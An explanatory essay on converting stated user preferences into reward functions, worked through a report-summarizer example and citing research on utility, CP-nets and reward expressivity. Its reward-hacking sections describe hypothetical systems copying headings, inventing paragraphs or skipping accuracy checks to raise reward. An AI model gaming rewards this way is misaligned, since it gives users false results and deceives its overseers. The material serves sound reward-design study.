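# How preferences stated in plain language become rewards for AI systems

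## What a preference says and what a reward needs

Reward design turns what people want from an automated system into numbers that the system can learn from. People mostly express their wishes in sentences, such as "part of a summary is better than nothing" or "I prefer it fast". Such a sentence only ranks one outcome above another. Training requires a number for everything the system might produce, so a designer has to supply what the sentence leaves out. Systems trained on different numbers can behave in opposite ways, even when all the numbers are consistent with the same sentence.

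### Reinforcement learning in brief

In reinforcement learning, a system tries different actions and shifts towards those that earn more reward. The system's policy is its way of choosing what to do in each situation. For a language model, the policy is the probability of each possible next word. A trajectory is one run of a task from start to end. The reward function is a rule that gives a number to what the system does or produces, and a trajectory's return is the sum of those numbers over the run.

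The same policy can end well on one run and badly on the next, so training aims to raise the expected return, which is the average return over all the runs the policy might produce, weighted by their probability. If π is the policy, τ a trajectory and G(τ) its return, the expected return is J(π) = E[G(τ)]. Many set-ups also discount rewards that come late in a run, but a summarizer that receives a single reward for the finished summary does not need discounting.

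For some tasks the reward function is easy to write. Knox, in *How to Specify Aligned Reinforcement Learning Problems*, gives the example of a board game that pays 1 for a win and 0 otherwise, so the expected return is the probability of winning. In another example, a system moving across a grid loses 1 point per step until it reaches the goal, so the return is minus the time taken. A summary has no such built-in score. *Deep reinforcement learning from human preferences* (2017) dropped the assumption that the environment supplies a reward and instead had a person compare two stretches of behaviour and pick the better one. The user's sentence about partial summaries gives the same type of information, since it ranks one thing above another without specifying by how much.

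### A system that summarizes a report

Suppose a system summarizes a report of ten parts. Eight are easy and take half a minute each. The other two are hard, take three minutes each, and hold the main findings. A full summary takes 8 × 0.5 + 2 × 3 = 10 minutes. A partial summary covers four easy parts in 2 minutes and contains none of the main findings. The system can also return an empty output, which takes no time, or a wrong summary. The user has said only "part of a summary is better than nothing" and "I prefer it fast".

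| Output | What it covers | Time | Value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full | all ten parts | 10 minutes | 1 |
| Partial | four easy parts | 2 minutes | p, somewhere between 0 and 1 |
| Empty | nothing | none | 0 |
| Wrong | varies | varies | still open |

The values measure only content, and the designer subtracts a separate penalty for each minute. The scale ranks a full summary above a partial one, although the user never stated that preference.

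### Ordinal and cardinal information

Ordinal information is about which of two outcomes is better, while cardinal information is also about how much better. The user's first sentence is purely ordinal. It requires p to be above 0, and the scale keeps p below 1, so a designer can choose any value in between, such as 0.01 or 0.99, and still satisfy the sentence.

If the system could always be sure of what it was about to produce, and the time taken did not matter, the difference would have no effect. A full summary earns more than a partial one at either value, so training would push towards full summaries. But suppose that an attempt at a full summary sometimes fails because the system reaches a length limit and returns nothing. Let q be the probability that the attempt succeeds. Its expected reward is q × 1 + (1 − q) × 0 = q, against p for the safe partial summary, so training favours the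 attempt whenever q is larger than p. The user could reasonably object to the result at either value. With p = 0.01, the system attempts the full summary even at a 2% chance of success, and the user gets an empty page 98 times out of 100. With p = 0.99, it summarises only four easy parts even where the full summary would succeed 98 times out of 100, and the user never gets the main findings.

Ordinal numbers cannot be meaningfully averaged. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory* (2015), one gamble gives an even chance of outcomes numbered 2 and 4, and another gives an even chance of outcomes numbered 0 and 5. The averages are 3 and 2.5, so the first gamble looks better. Replacing the 5 with a 10 keeps the four outcomes in the same order but changes the averages to 3 and 5, so the second gamble now looks better. Expected return is also an average, so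 a reward function built on ordinal information alone depends on which numbers the designer happened to choose.

In Knox's driving example, a reward function gives −50 for a crash, 0 for staying parked and 10 for a successful drive, which ranks the three outcomes correctly. A policy that succeeds 90% of the time and crashes 10% of the time then scores 0.9 × 10 − 0.1 × 50 = 4 on average. That is higher than the score for staying parked, although the person in the example would rather stay parked. Any crash value below −90 would have put this policy below staying parked, but the order of the three outcomes would be the same, so nobody could have known from that order that −50 was too high.

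In *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2022) worked out which reward functions remain possible after an unlimited amount of data of a given kind. Error-free comparisons between trajectories leave too many candidates to guarantee the best policy when the environment involves chance. Comparisons between gambles over trajectories provide much more information, because they fix the return of every possible trajectory except for the choice of a zero point and a unit.

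Rewards need amounts for adding up results across tasks, as well as for dealing with chance. Suppose that two versions of the summarizer each handle ten reports. Version A writes full summaries of three and returns nothing for the other seven, while version B writes a partial summary of every one. If a full summary earns 1, a partial summary p and no summary 0, then A earns 3 in total and B earns 10p, so A is better if p is below 0.3 and B is better if p is above it. B does better on seven of the ten reports in both cases, so counting wins can't show which version is better overall.

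Whitfill and Slocum (2025), in *Beyond Ordinal Preferences*, make the same argument about language models. In their example, one model removes a dangerous medical error from one answer, an improvement worth 100, while a rival improves the style of two other answers, worth 0.2 each. The rival wins two of the three comparisons but is a much worse model overall. They prove that no training method that uses only judgments of the form "this response is better than that one" can pick the most preferred model in every case. They also tracked 100 examples during a run of direct preference optimization, a common way to train language models on comparisons. The overall error fell, but 27% of those examples ended up worse than at the start. The training traded off some prompts against others without data on which mattered more.

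In principle, how often people choose one option over another can reveal how far apart the two are, provided people make more mistakes between options that are close together. Training from comparisons commonly relies on an assumption of this kind, the Bradley-Terry model. Skalse and colleagues confirm that comparisons with this sort of noise carry cardinal information, but they stress that the result depends heavily on the exact form of the noise and on unlimited data. Whitfill and Slocum doubt that human choices fit the model. Nearly everyone picks the text without the obvious spelling mistake, and nearly everyone picks correct medical advice over dangerous advice, so the model assigns both gaps the same size. Most datasets also contain each pair only once. The method can't work for the summarizer in any case, because a user who has said one sentence once has given no frequencies.

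### What the designer may choose freely

A cardinal scale still leaves two free choices, the zero point and the unit. The Stanford entry uses three holiday destinations, with Amsterdam the worst, Cardiff the best and Bangkok three quarters of the way up. On a scale from 0 to 1 Bangkok gets 0.75, and on a scale from 1 to 5 it gets 4. The information is the same. Setting full to 1 and empty to 0 therefore commits the designer to nothing beyond their order, and p carries everything else. (The three quarters come from asking which gamble between Cardiff and Amsterdam is exactly as good as Bangkok, and a similar question can yield p.)

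Multiplying every reward by the same positive number never changes which policies are best, but Knox notes that adding a constant to every step's reward is harmless only if all runs have the same length. Adding a point for every finished output, even an empty one, doesn't change how summaries rank. But if the system got an extra point for each minute of work, the full summary would gain 10 points and the partial one 2, which would reward the system for being slow.

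All this assumes that one number per outcome can capture what a person wants. The usual justification is a theorem that John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern published in the 1940s. If a person can compare every pair of gambles, never ranks them in a circle and meets two further consistency conditions, then the outcomes can be assigned numbers so that the person always prefers the gamble with the higher average. Lambert, in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, points out that real preferences drift over time and change with how the options are displayed on a screen. A broader claim, the reward hypothesis, is that all goals amount to maximizing the expected sum of a single reward signal. Bowling, Martin and colleagues (2023), in *Settling the Reward Hypothesis*, specify what a goal must be like for this claim to hold, without accepting or rejecting it outright. The assumption is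 fairly mild with one user and four kinds of output, but it matters more when a designer combines the wishes of many people into one number.

### Reward hacking

Reward hacking means raising the reward in ways that do not serve what the designer meant it to represent. Suppose the summarizer earns 0.1 for each of the report's ten parts whose heading appears in the output. A full summary earns 1 and an empty output earns 0, as the scale requires. But the system can also earn 1 in a few seconds by copying out only the ten headings, which gives the user a table of contents instead of a summary.

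In *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022) formally compare the reward the designer wrote, called the proxy, with the true reward, which represents what the designer wanted. The two are hackable if they rank any pair of policies in opposite order. A proxy that gives 1 for copying headings and 0.4 for an honest partial summary is hackable, because the user would rank the honest summary first.

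By this definition, almost every imperfect reward is hackable. If policies may act at random, as language models do, a proxy reward is unhackable only when it ranks all policies exactly as the true reward does, or when one of the two rewards gives every policy the same value. Suppose the true value of p, the reward for a partial summary, is 0.5 and the designer writes 0.6. One policy always produces a partial summary. Another produces a full summary with probability 0.55 and an empty output otherwise. The first policy scores higher under the written reward, 0.6 to 0.55, but lower under the true reward, 0.5 to 0.55. However small the error in p, the two rewards will rank some pair of policies in opposite orders.

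This is less serious than it sounds. The mistake reduces the value to the user by only 0.05, whereas the copied headings eliminate it, and the definition requires only that a bad pair exist, even if training never reaches it. Skalse and colleagues call their definitions conservative. They also show that some simplified rewards are safe when the system has a limited list of policies to choose from. In their example, a robot cleans three equally valuable rooms. A reward that counts the attic and the bedroom but ignores the kitchen never ranks a worse result above a better one, but a reward that counts only the attic ranks a clean attic above a clean bedroom and kitchen together.

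The problem has several names. *Reward Function Design*, an introductory guide, treats "specification gaming", "outer misalignment" and "Goodhart's law" as near-synonyms, and notes that the meaning of "reward hacking" has changed recently. Goodhart's law is the older observation that a measure stops being a good measure once people make it a target. In the best-known illustration, retold in *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies* (2026), a cleaning robot rewarded for seeing no mess closes its cameras.

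### The order of the work

*Reward Design Agent for Reinforcement Learning* (Lee, Subramanian and colleagues, 2026) defines the task as a search: given an instruction, an environment and a learning method, find the reward function that produces the trained policy whose behaviour most closely follows the instruction. Success therefore depends on how the trained policy behaves, and a high reward does not prove success. In one example, a humanoid robot is instructed to push a package to a target. If the reward depends mostly on the package getting there, the robot may learn to throw it.

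For the summarizer, the designer first turns the user's sentences into a ranking of outcomes, with gaps where the user said nothing. The designer fills those gaps by asking the user or by making an assumption and writing it down. Next, the designer sets values for p and for a wrong summary, then a penalty for each minute, and combines content, speed and any other wishes into a single reward. A language model may do part of the writing or scoring. Before training, the designer checks that the reward ranks a set of sample runs as the user would. During training, the designer keeps reading the summaries, because the reward may rise without the summaries improving.

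## From a sentence to a ranking of outcomes

The user's two sentences describe kinds of output, but the system has to choose between particular outputs. "I prefer it fast" compares fast outputs with slow ones in general, but it doesn't directly compare a partial summary after 2 minutes with a full one after 10. The designer needs a rule for turning the general sentence into comparisons between particular outputs, and the most obvious rule gives absurd results.

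### Why the obvious reading fails

On the obvious reading, "high-paying jobs are better than low-paying jobs" means that every high-paying job is at least as good as every low-paying one. Doyle and Wellman (1994), in *Representing Preferences as Ceteris Paribus Comparatives*, showed that if the same person also prefers short hours to long hours, this reading implies that a high-paying job with long hours and a low-paying job with short hours are equally good. This is because the high-paying job must be at least as good given the preference about pay, and the low-paying job must be at least as good given the preference about hours.

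Adding more preferences does not help. Doyle and Wellman proved that if the properties a person mentions can vary separately, there are only three levels of goodness, however many properties there are. Outcomes with every good property are at the top, outcomes with none are at the bottom, and all the others tie. A job with four good properties out of five is then only as good as a job with one. The person can't correct this by adding that they prefer high pay and long hours to low pay and short hours, because that contradicts the tie.

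Under this reading, a slow partial summary from the summarizer is exactly as good as an empty page delivered immediately, because the summary is more complete and the page arrives sooner.

### Comparing outcomes that are otherwise alike

When people state a preference, they usually mean that it holds if all else is equal, which the literature calls a *ceteris paribus* preference. *CP-nets* (Boutilier, Brafman and colleagues, 2004) quotes an example from the philosopher Sven Ove Hansson, who told his wife that a round table was better than a square one for their living room. He meant that a round table would be better than a square one of similar height, wood and price, not that any round table would be better than any square one.

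Doyle and Wellman turned the idea into a definition. Property P is at least as good as property Q if, for any two outcomes that are otherwise alike, the one with P but not Q is at least as good as the one with Q but not P. Whoever applies the definition has to decide what "otherwise alike" means, and the answer may differ between comparisons.

To apply this to the summarizer, the designer can describe each output by its content (full, partial or empty) and its speed (fast, meaning up to 2 minutes, or slow, meaning about 10). That gives six outputs. Some are imaginary for now, such as a full summary in 2 minutes. A slow empty output is what the user gets when a long attempt hits the length limit. Wrong summaries are left out here because neither sentence is about correctness. The two sentences rank these pairs:

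- "Part of a summary is better than nothing" puts fast partial above fast empty, and slow partial above slow empty.
- "I prefer it fast" puts fast full above slow full, fast partial above slow partial, and fast empty above slow empty.

Combining them also puts fast partial above slow empty. That makes six pairs out of fifteen. Eight of the other nine involve a full summary, because the user never said that a full summary is better than a partial one. If the designer assumes so, all else equal, the number of ranked pairs rises to twelve. Three pairs are still open:

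- slow full against fast partial
- slow full against fast empty
- slow partial against fast empty

In each of these, one output has better content and the other is faster. As Boutilier and colleagues point out, all-else-equal statements don't specify how to trade one feature off against another. They identify the best combination, here a full summary in 2 minutes, but don't help when that combination is unavailable.

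The result also depends on how the designer groups running times. The three outputs the system can produce take 10 minutes, 2 minutes and no time. If only outputs with identical running times count as alike, the sentences don't rank any of these three against each other. Even the choice between a partial summary after 2 minutes and an immediate empty page is then a trade-off between content and time. "Part of a summary is better than nothing" applies to that pair only because the designer put both times under "fast".

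Doyle and Wellman mention a different approach, proposed by Boutilier in 1993, that compares outcomes in the most normal circumstances. On that reading, "part of a summary is better than nothing" would compare a typical partial summary with a typical empty page, which is probably what the user had in mind. But "I prefer it fast" would compare a typical fast output, the partial summary, with a typical slow one, the full summary, so a casual remark about speed would settle the most important trade-off in the task. The all-else-equal reading is more cautious and shows the designer which questions are still open.

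### From rules to a graph and from a graph to numbers

McGeachie and Doyle (2002), in *Utility Functions for Ceteris Paribus Preferences*, describe an algorithm that turns all-else-equal preferences into numbers. It works with yes-or-no features. Three are enough for the summarizer: whether the output covers any of the report, whether it covers all of it, and whether it is fast. With 1 for yes and 0 for no, a fast partial summary is 101 and a slow full one is 110.

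The algorithm first translates each sentence into a rule that compares two patterns. A star stands for any value that is the same on both sides, so each rule covers several pairs of outcomes. "I prefer it fast" becomes `**1 > **0`, and "part of a summary is better than nothing" becomes `10* > 00*`.

Next, the algorithm draws a graph with a node for each output. For every pair of outputs that a rule covers, it adds an arrow from the better output to the worse one. The user's two sentences produce five arrows. One output is better than another if a path of arrows leads from the first to the second.

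If a path in the graph returns to its starting point, the user's stated preferences are inconsistent. Suppose the user adds two remarks, "if it takes ten minutes, don't bother" and "I'd rather wait for the full summary than get a partial one". The first puts fast empty above slow full, and the second puts slow full above fast partial. Because fast partial is already above fast empty, the arrows form a circle. Any two of the three statements are compatible, so a designer who only compared them in pairs would miss the problem. The graph can't show which statement the user would withdraw, so the designer has to ask the user.

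If the graph has no circles, the algorithm can read numbers off it. McGeachie and Doyle give four ways to do this:

- The minimizing function counts the steps on the longest path leading away from an output.
- The descendant function counts all the outputs that can be reached from it.
- The maximizing function takes the length of the longest path in the whole graph and subtracts the longest path leading to the output.
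- The topological function puts all outputs in a single line that respects the arrows and numbers them from the bottom.

The table shows the results for the user's two sentences alone. It uses one of several possible lines for the topological function.

| Output | Minimizing | Descendant | Maximizing | Topological |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fast full | 1 | 1 | 2 | 2 |
| Slow full | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
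| Fast partial | 2 | 3 | 2 | 6 |
| Slow partial | 1 | 1 | 1 | 4 |
| Fast empty | 1 | 1 | 1 | 5 |
| Slow empty | 0 | 0 | 0 | 3 |

All four columns keep the order of the six pairs that the user's sentences rank, but they differ on almost everything else. The minimizing function gives a slow full summary the same value as an empty page after ten minutes, and the topological function gives it even less. Neither result breaks a rule, because no rule compares a full summary with anything less complete. McGeachie and Doyle state that the algorithm may order unranked outputs "as convenient".

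Assuming that a full summary beats a partial one at the same speed adds two arrows and removes the worst of these results, but it doesn't settle the choice between a fast partial summary and a slow full one. The minimizing and maximizing functions now give both a 2. The descendant function scores the partial summary higher, 3 to 2, and the topological function can rank either one first.

The sizes of the numbers also depend on which outcomes the designer happens to list. With speed held fixed, the minimizing function now places a partial summary halfway between an empty output and a full one, which would mean p = 0.5. If the designer adds a seven-part summary between partial and full, p drops to one third, even though the user's opinion of a four-part summary has not changed. The algorithm thus gives only the order of the outcomes, and the designer has to find out some other way how much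 better one outcome is than another.

The method can also require a lot of computation, because N yes-or-no features allow 2^N different outputs. *Efficient Utility Functions for Ceteris Paribus Preferences* (McGeachie and Doyle, 2002) reduces the computation by sorting the features into groups that do not affect one another. The program scores each group separately and adds the scores with suitable weights. It starts by assuming that every feature is independent, then searches for pairs of rules that prove otherwise. If one rule favours partial summaries for urgent requests and another favours full summaries for ordinary ones, the preference about content reverses with urgency, so the two features belong in one group.

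### Preferences that depend on circumstances

Boutilier and colleagues designed the CP-net, or conditional preference network, for preferences about one feature that depend on other features. For each feature, the user names its parents, which are the other features that affect the preference. The user then ranks the feature's possible values for every combination of its parents' values. In one of their examples, a diner prefers fish soup to vegetable soup. Soup is the parent of wine because the diner wants white wine with fish soup but red wine with vegetable soup.

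These statements rank all four possible dinners. Fish soup with white wine comes first, followed by fish soup with red wine, vegetable soup with red wine, and vegetable soup with white wine. The diner never said whether the wrong soup is worse than the wrong wine, but the statements imply that it is. The second and third dinners differ only in the soup, so the preference for fish soup puts the second ahead. A parent therefore takes priority over the features that depend on it, which the user may not have intended.

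If no feature depends on itself through a chain of parents, at least one ranking satisfies all the statements. A program can then easily find the best outcome by going through the features from parents to children and picking the preferred value of each.

Suppose the summarizer's user adds "if it is urgent, partial beats full", but still prefers a full summary for ordinary requests. Urgency becomes the parent of content. The designer might also record that the user doesn't mind whether a request is urgent, but Boutilier and colleagues show that this kind of indifference causes a contradiction. An urgent partial summary beats an urgent full one, which is as good as an ordinary full one. The ordinary full summary beats an ordinary partial one, which is as good as an urgent partial one, so the urgent partial summary would have to be better than itself. To avoid this, the designer can treat urgency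 as a fact about the request and compare outputs only when their requests have the same urgency.

The all-else-equal reading is also too literal here. It would rank a partial summary above a full one even if both took 2 minutes, which hardly any user would mean. The user is comparing two packages, a fast partial summary and a slow full one. McGeachie and Doyle's rules can compare packages directly, so the designer can add an arrow from fast partial to slow full in the graph for urgent requests. A full summary still ranks above a partial one at the same speed. The new sentence fills the most important gap in the ranking, but only for urgent requests, and the designer still has to decide what counts as urgent.

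### Strict priority

If a ranking covers a finite list of outputs and contains no contradictions, the outputs can always be given numbers that match it. This may not be possible when outcomes vary continuously and one quantity has strict priority over another, so the second matters only when outcomes tie on the first. Such an order is called lexicographic, because dictionaries sort words the same way, by the first letter and then by the second.

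Suppose the user cares about coverage first and speed second. An ordinary reward can express this priority if the system covers the report in whole parts and no run lasts longer than 10 minutes. The designer gives 0.1 for each part covered and subtracts less than 0.01 per minute, so the penalty for a full 10-minute run is smaller than the reward for one part.

If coverage can take any value between 0 and 1, no single scale can rank outputs by coverage first and speed second. At each level of coverage, a fast output must score higher than a slow one, which leaves a gap between their scores. Gaps for different levels can't overlap, because more coverage must always score higher. Each gap contains at least one fraction, so every level of coverage would have a fraction of its own. That is impossible, because there are more levels of coverage than fractions.

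Probabilities are continuous even when coverage is rounded and there are only a few possible outputs. Suppose the user considers a wrong summary so bad that no gain in content justifies any risk of one. The designer sets its reward at −99, with p = 0.5 and no time penalty. If an attempt at a full summary goes wrong with probability ε, its expected reward is (1 − ε) − 99ε = 1 − 100ε. This exceeds 0.5 whenever ε is below 0.5%, so the system will accept any risk below one wrong summary in 200. A reward of −999 lowers the limit to one in 2,000, but no finite penalty brings it to zero.

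*Beyond Scalar Rewards* (Shakerinava, Ravanbakhsh and Oberman, 2025) traces the problem to continuity, one of the conditions in von Neumann and Morgenstern's theorem. Continuity requires that for any three outcomes, some gamble between the best and the worst is exactly as good as the middle one. A user who rejects every risk of a wrong summary violates this condition. Melvin Hausner proved in 1954 that such preferences still have a numerical form if the other conditions hold, but each outcome then needs a list of numbers that are compared in order. For a single infinitely bad outcome, two numbers are enough. The system first minimizes the probability of that outcome and then, among equally safe policies, maximizes the ordinary expected reward.

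This expresses strict priority faithfully, but few users want strict priority. Under it, even the tiniest gain in safety outweighs any gain in usefulness. Two trained policies will rarely carry exactly the same risk, so the ordinary reward would hardly ever affect which one ranks higher. Shakerinava and colleagues mention an earlier method that allows some slack in each objective, and a large finite penalty has a similar effect. Either is closer to what most users want.

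### Preferences that step-by-step rewards cannot express

Many systems receive rewards throughout a run. In the standard set-up, each reward depends only on the current situation and action, not on what happened earlier. Researchers call this a Markov reward.

Suppose the summarizer writes up two parts of the report, one after the other, and the user wants both in bullet points or both in prose. Let b₁ and b₂ be the rewards for writing each part in bullet points, and t₁ and t₂ the rewards for prose. The consistent summaries earn b₁ + b₂ and t₁ + t₂, while the mixed ones earn b₁ + t₂ and t₁ + b₂. Each pair adds up to the same total, b₁ + b₂ + t₁ + t₂, so the two consistent summaries can't both score higher than the two mixed ones, whatever numbers the designer chooses.

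In *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward*, Abel, Dabney and colleagues (2021) proved that impossible cases like this exist whether a task consists of a set of acceptable policies, a partial ranking of policies or a partial ranking of trajectories. One example is a system on a grid that should always move in the same direction, whichever direction that is. They also tested random tasks in small environments, mostly with four states and three actions. In nearly every setting, some tasks had no suitable reward.

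They also give efficient algorithms that either find a suitable reward or establish that none exists. The algorithms turn the required comparisons into inequalities and look for numbers that satisfy all of them. The algorithms only work if the designer knows the environment well. A task may have a suitable reward in each of two environments but no single reward that works in both.

The summarizer can be fixed easily by including all the text so far in the description of the current situation, so that a reward for the second part can depend on the format of the first. A single reward for the finished summary also works. A language model's situation normally includes the text so far, so this limit affects robots and game-playing systems more than text generators.

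Other limits also apply to text generators. Skalse and Abate (2024), in *On the Limitations of Markovian Rewards*, asked when a designer can merge several rewards into one that ranks all policies correctly. They proved that this is possible only if the intended ranking orders policies by a weighted sum of the separate expected rewards. Suppose the user wants wrong summaries in at most 1% of runs and, within that limit, as much coverage as possible. The weight on the rate of wrong summaries would have to be zero below 1%, where the rate makes no difference, but nonzero above 1%, where only the rate matters. No single reward captures this preference, even one given only at the end.

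Skalse and Abate also discuss instructions about what a system could do, such as "you should always be *able* to return to the start state". A designer who knows the environment can list the states from which return is possible and penalize all others. No ordinary reward works across all environments, because a state that allows return in one environment may not allow it in another.

These results depend on Skalse and Abate's demanding requirement that a reward rank every pair of policies correctly. They note that the problem becomes trivial if the reward only has to make one fixed policy the best. They defend the stricter standard by arguing that training rarely finds the best policy, so the ranking of the others matters. Specialized training methods exist for several of the excluded preferences, including strict priority and limits like the 1% rule. A designer who needs one of these can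 change the training method instead of searching for a reward that doesn't exist.

### Incomplete preferences

Users may also leave a pair of outcomes unranked because they cannot rank the two themselves. Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, object that reward functions assume complete preferences, meaning that for any two outcomes, a person either prefers one or finds them equally good. But people's values may have no common measure, so someone may be unable to say how much promptness would make up for missing content.

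Having no preference between two outcomes is different from finding them equally good. If someone found a full summary after 10 minutes and a partial one after 2 minutes exactly equal, they would prefer the full summary if it took 9 minutes instead. Someone who has no preference may still have none after that improvement. A single number per outcome can't represent this, because two numbers are either equal or one is higher.

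The best reply is that a reward doesn't have to describe what the user prefers. The system must return something for every report, even if the user has no opinion about which output is better. In Abel and colleagues' framework, a task may be a partial ranking, and the reward only has to respect the pairs in it. Giving two unranked outputs different numbers then decides between them for the user without claiming that the user prefers one.

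This reply justifies using numbers, but not any particular numbers. The four functions above are all consistent with the same sentences, yet some would lead to opposite choices between a fast partial summary and a slow full one. If the user has no preference between the two, the designer makes that choice. Asking the user may help, though Zhi-Xuan and colleagues argue that people construct their preferences from reasons and values. If so, asking may create a preference the user did not have before.

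Their objection is strongest for systems that act across many areas of a person's life. They accept rewards for narrow tasks where people are willing to weigh their values against one another, and summarizing a report is a plausible example. Even there, the designer can use one of the alternatives they list and give an outcome a range of values instead of a single number. Suppose the user's statements are compatible with any p from 0.3 to 0.6, and time does not matter. Whatever p is within that range, the system should attempt a full summary if attempts succeed 80% of the time and choose the partial summary if they succeed 20% of the time. The exact value of p changes the decision only when the success rate is between 30% and 60%.

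## Settling what the words leave open

In the summarizer's graph, "fast" and "partial" are properties that an output either has or lacks. The user never defined either word, and a program can't apply a word without a definition. Two designers who agree on every arrow in the graph could still define its terms differently and build systems that behave differently.

### What the two sentences leave open

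A user who says "I prefer it fast" hasn't specified what to measure. Suppose the summarizer writes one paragraph for each part of the report and shows each one as soon as it is ready. The user may care about the wait for the first paragraph, the wait for the last one, or the number of tokens (the short pieces of text that a language model produces one at a time). If all paragraphs are equally long, counting paragraphs can replace counting tokens.

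| Run | First paragraph | Last paragraph | Paragraphs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full, easy parts first | 0.5 minutes | 10 minutes | 10 |
| Full, hard parts first | 3 minutes | 10 minutes | 10 |
| Partial | 0.5 minutes | 2 minutes | 4 |

A full summary that starts with the easy parts is as fast as a partial one if speed is measured by the wait for the first paragraph. It takes five times as long to reach the last paragraph and uses two and a half times as many tokens. The choice of measure affects what the system learns. Rewarding an early first paragraph teaches it to leave the hard parts, which include the main findings, until the end. If the reward is for a low token count, the system can spend an hour reading before it writes anything.

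"Part of a summary" could mean four of the ten parts covered in full, or a thin version with one sentence on each of the ten. The thin version at least mentions the main findings, which the four easy parts leave out. A reward of 0.1 for each part mentioned gives the thin version 1 and the four-part version 0.4. If the reward is instead 0.1 for each part covered in full, the thin version gets 0 and the four-part version still gets 0.4.

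"Fast" also needs a point of comparison. Two minutes is slow for a search engine and fast for a human assistant. A fixed limit of 2 minutes treats runs of 3 and 10 minutes as equally slow. Comparing each run with the one before can be worse. Suppose the system earns a point whenever it beats its previous time, and training adds up the points over many runs. A system that alternates between 10 and 2 minutes earns a point every second run, while one that always takes 2 minutes earns nothing after its first improvement.

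A stated preference can also leave its scope open. A user who said "I prefer it fast" ten minutes before a meeting may feel differently about a contract they are about to sign. A reward function applies the preference to every report it scores, including kinds the user never had in mind.

Finally, neither sentence mentions accuracy. Few people would conclude that the user doesn't mind errors, but a designer working only from the words could overlook them. For the other ambiguities, the designer can write down provisional answers: the clock stops when the summary is complete, "part" means whole parts, "fast" means fewer minutes on the same report, and both wishes hold for ordinary reports. Accuracy is more urgent, because training can damage an attribute that the reward leaves out.

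### Why omitted attributes can get worse

*Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) studies a system whose reward covers only some of the things its user cares about. In the model, the state of the world has L attributes, and the user's utility rises with each of them. The reward, or proxy, depends on only J of them, where J is smaller than L. All the attributes draw on the same limited resource, such as time, money or space on a screen.

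Their first theorem states that if the system settles on a final state, every omitted attribute ends up at its lowest possible value. If an omitted attribute were still above its minimum, the system could earn more reward by lowering it slightly and using the freed resources to raise an attribute in the proxy, so the state would not be final.

One of their examples is a website that recommends content. The designer cares equally about advertising revenue, the quality of engagement, the diversity of content and the well-being of the community, and the squares of the four values can add up to at most 100. The best mix gives each attribute 5, for a total of 20. Maximizing a proxy that counts only revenue and engagement gives those two about 7.1 each and leaves nothing for the others, so the total is about 14. In their simulation the designer's utility rises at first, levels off, and then drops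 below where it started, while the proxy keeps improving.

A low value for an omitted attribute need not be a disaster, and the first theorem doesn't claim that it is. The second theorem gives the conditions under which optimizing an incomplete proxy eventually pushes the user's utility below any level one cares to name:

- The attributes share a limit, so beyond some point more of one means less of another.
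- The user's utility rises with every attribute, and the proxy rises with every attribute it includes.
- The proxy stays the same throughout.
- The system optimizes the proxy completely instead of stopping early.
- Moving far enough in any direction leads to states that are either impossible or very bad for the user. (Formally, the possible states above any given level of utility form a compact set.)
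- At least one omitted attribute can fall far enough to do that much damage.

The summarizer meets some of these conditions. Suppose it spends three minutes on each hard part, including one minute checking its figures against the report. Dropping the checks shortens a full summary from 10 minutes to 8 and leaves the coverage unchanged, so a reward for coverage and speed favours dropping them. If the reward only requires a paragraph for each part, it is faster still to invent the two hard paragraphs without reading those parts. But the reward doesn't favour adding further errors to the easy parts, because they save no time. Accuracy therefore falls, as in the theorem, but only as far as errors save effort. It may stay well above its minimum, so the theorem's stronger conclusion doesn't carry over to this case.

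Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell also describe two ways to avoid this loss. The first is to stop the system from changing the attributes that the proxy omits. Any gain on the proxy is then a real gain, but someone has to know which attributes to hold constant. For the summarizer, the designer could measure the error rate before training and reject any later version that makes more errors. The second is to revise the proxy regularly so that it includes the attributes where a bit more effort would currently help the user most. This guarantees improvement only if the system never wastes resources and changes things slowly enough for people to react. If it can waste resources, the only guaranteed way to avoid a loss is to switch it off immediately. In their model, combining the two methods leads to the best possible state. Both methods require more information from the user than the original sentences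 contain.

### Asking the user

The most direct remedy is to ask the user, and a language model can help find the questions. *Learning Transferable Latent User Preferences for Human-Aligned Decision Making* (2026) describes CLIPR, a system that looks through a set of example decisions for attributes that differ between the options in at least one example and that its conversation with the user hasn't yet settled. For example, if the user has already said they like cold drinks, CLIPR asks only about sweetness and healthiness.

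A system like CLIPR generates questions only about attributes that vary across its examples. If every sample summary is accurate, none of the questions will cover accuracy, so the designer should include some inaccurate summaries.

In *Eliciting Human Preferences with Language Models*, Li, Tamkin and colleagues (2023) had language models question users in ordinary language. They compared this with learning from labelled examples, algorithms that choose which examples a person should label, and prompts that users write themselves. They found that free-form questioning was "(sometimes)" more accurate and less effortful, but they call the evidence initial.

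A good question has a different answer under each reading of the user's words. To find out whether the user cares about the wait for the first paragraph or the last, the designer can show them two runs that produce the same full summary. One displays each paragraph as it is written and finishes after 10 minutes, and the other displays everything at once after 8. A user who cares about the first paragraph will pick the first run, and a user who cares about the last will pick the second. Comparing two runs that both display everything at once would not distinguish these users, because both would pick the shorter run.

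In *Asking Smarter Questions*, Merker, Walker and Bobu (2026) automated this choice for a simulated robot arm that carries a cup of coffee past a person and a laptop. The reward is a weighted sum of features such as the distance to the laptop. The robot first learns from demonstrations, in which people usually attend to some features and neglect others. An earlier method sorts the features into well taught, poorly taught and irrelevant. The robot keeps what it learned about the well-taught features and sets the weights of the irrelevant ones close to zero. For the poorly taught features, it discards the demonstrations and treats all weights as equally likely. It then asks the user to compare the two movements whose comparison should most reduce its remaining uncertainty. Nearly all of that uncertainty concerns the poorly taught features, so the movements differ in those.

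In simulation, this method beat the standard way of choosing questions by 13% after five questions and 11% after ten, averaged over 20 set-ups. In a study with 12 people, it also learned better rewards, and results improved further when the robot told people which feature to focus on. The robot in the study had the correct list of poorly taught features, so the study didn't test what happens when the list is wrong.

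Telling people which feature to focus on made the questions easier, but one participant wasn't sure how much priority to give that feature over the others. In simulations with one poorly taught feature, performance peaked after a few focused questions and then declined, because the answers contain no information about how to weigh that feature against the rest. Asking the summarizer's user which of two summaries is more accurate has the same limit, because the answer only ranks the two summaries by accuracy.

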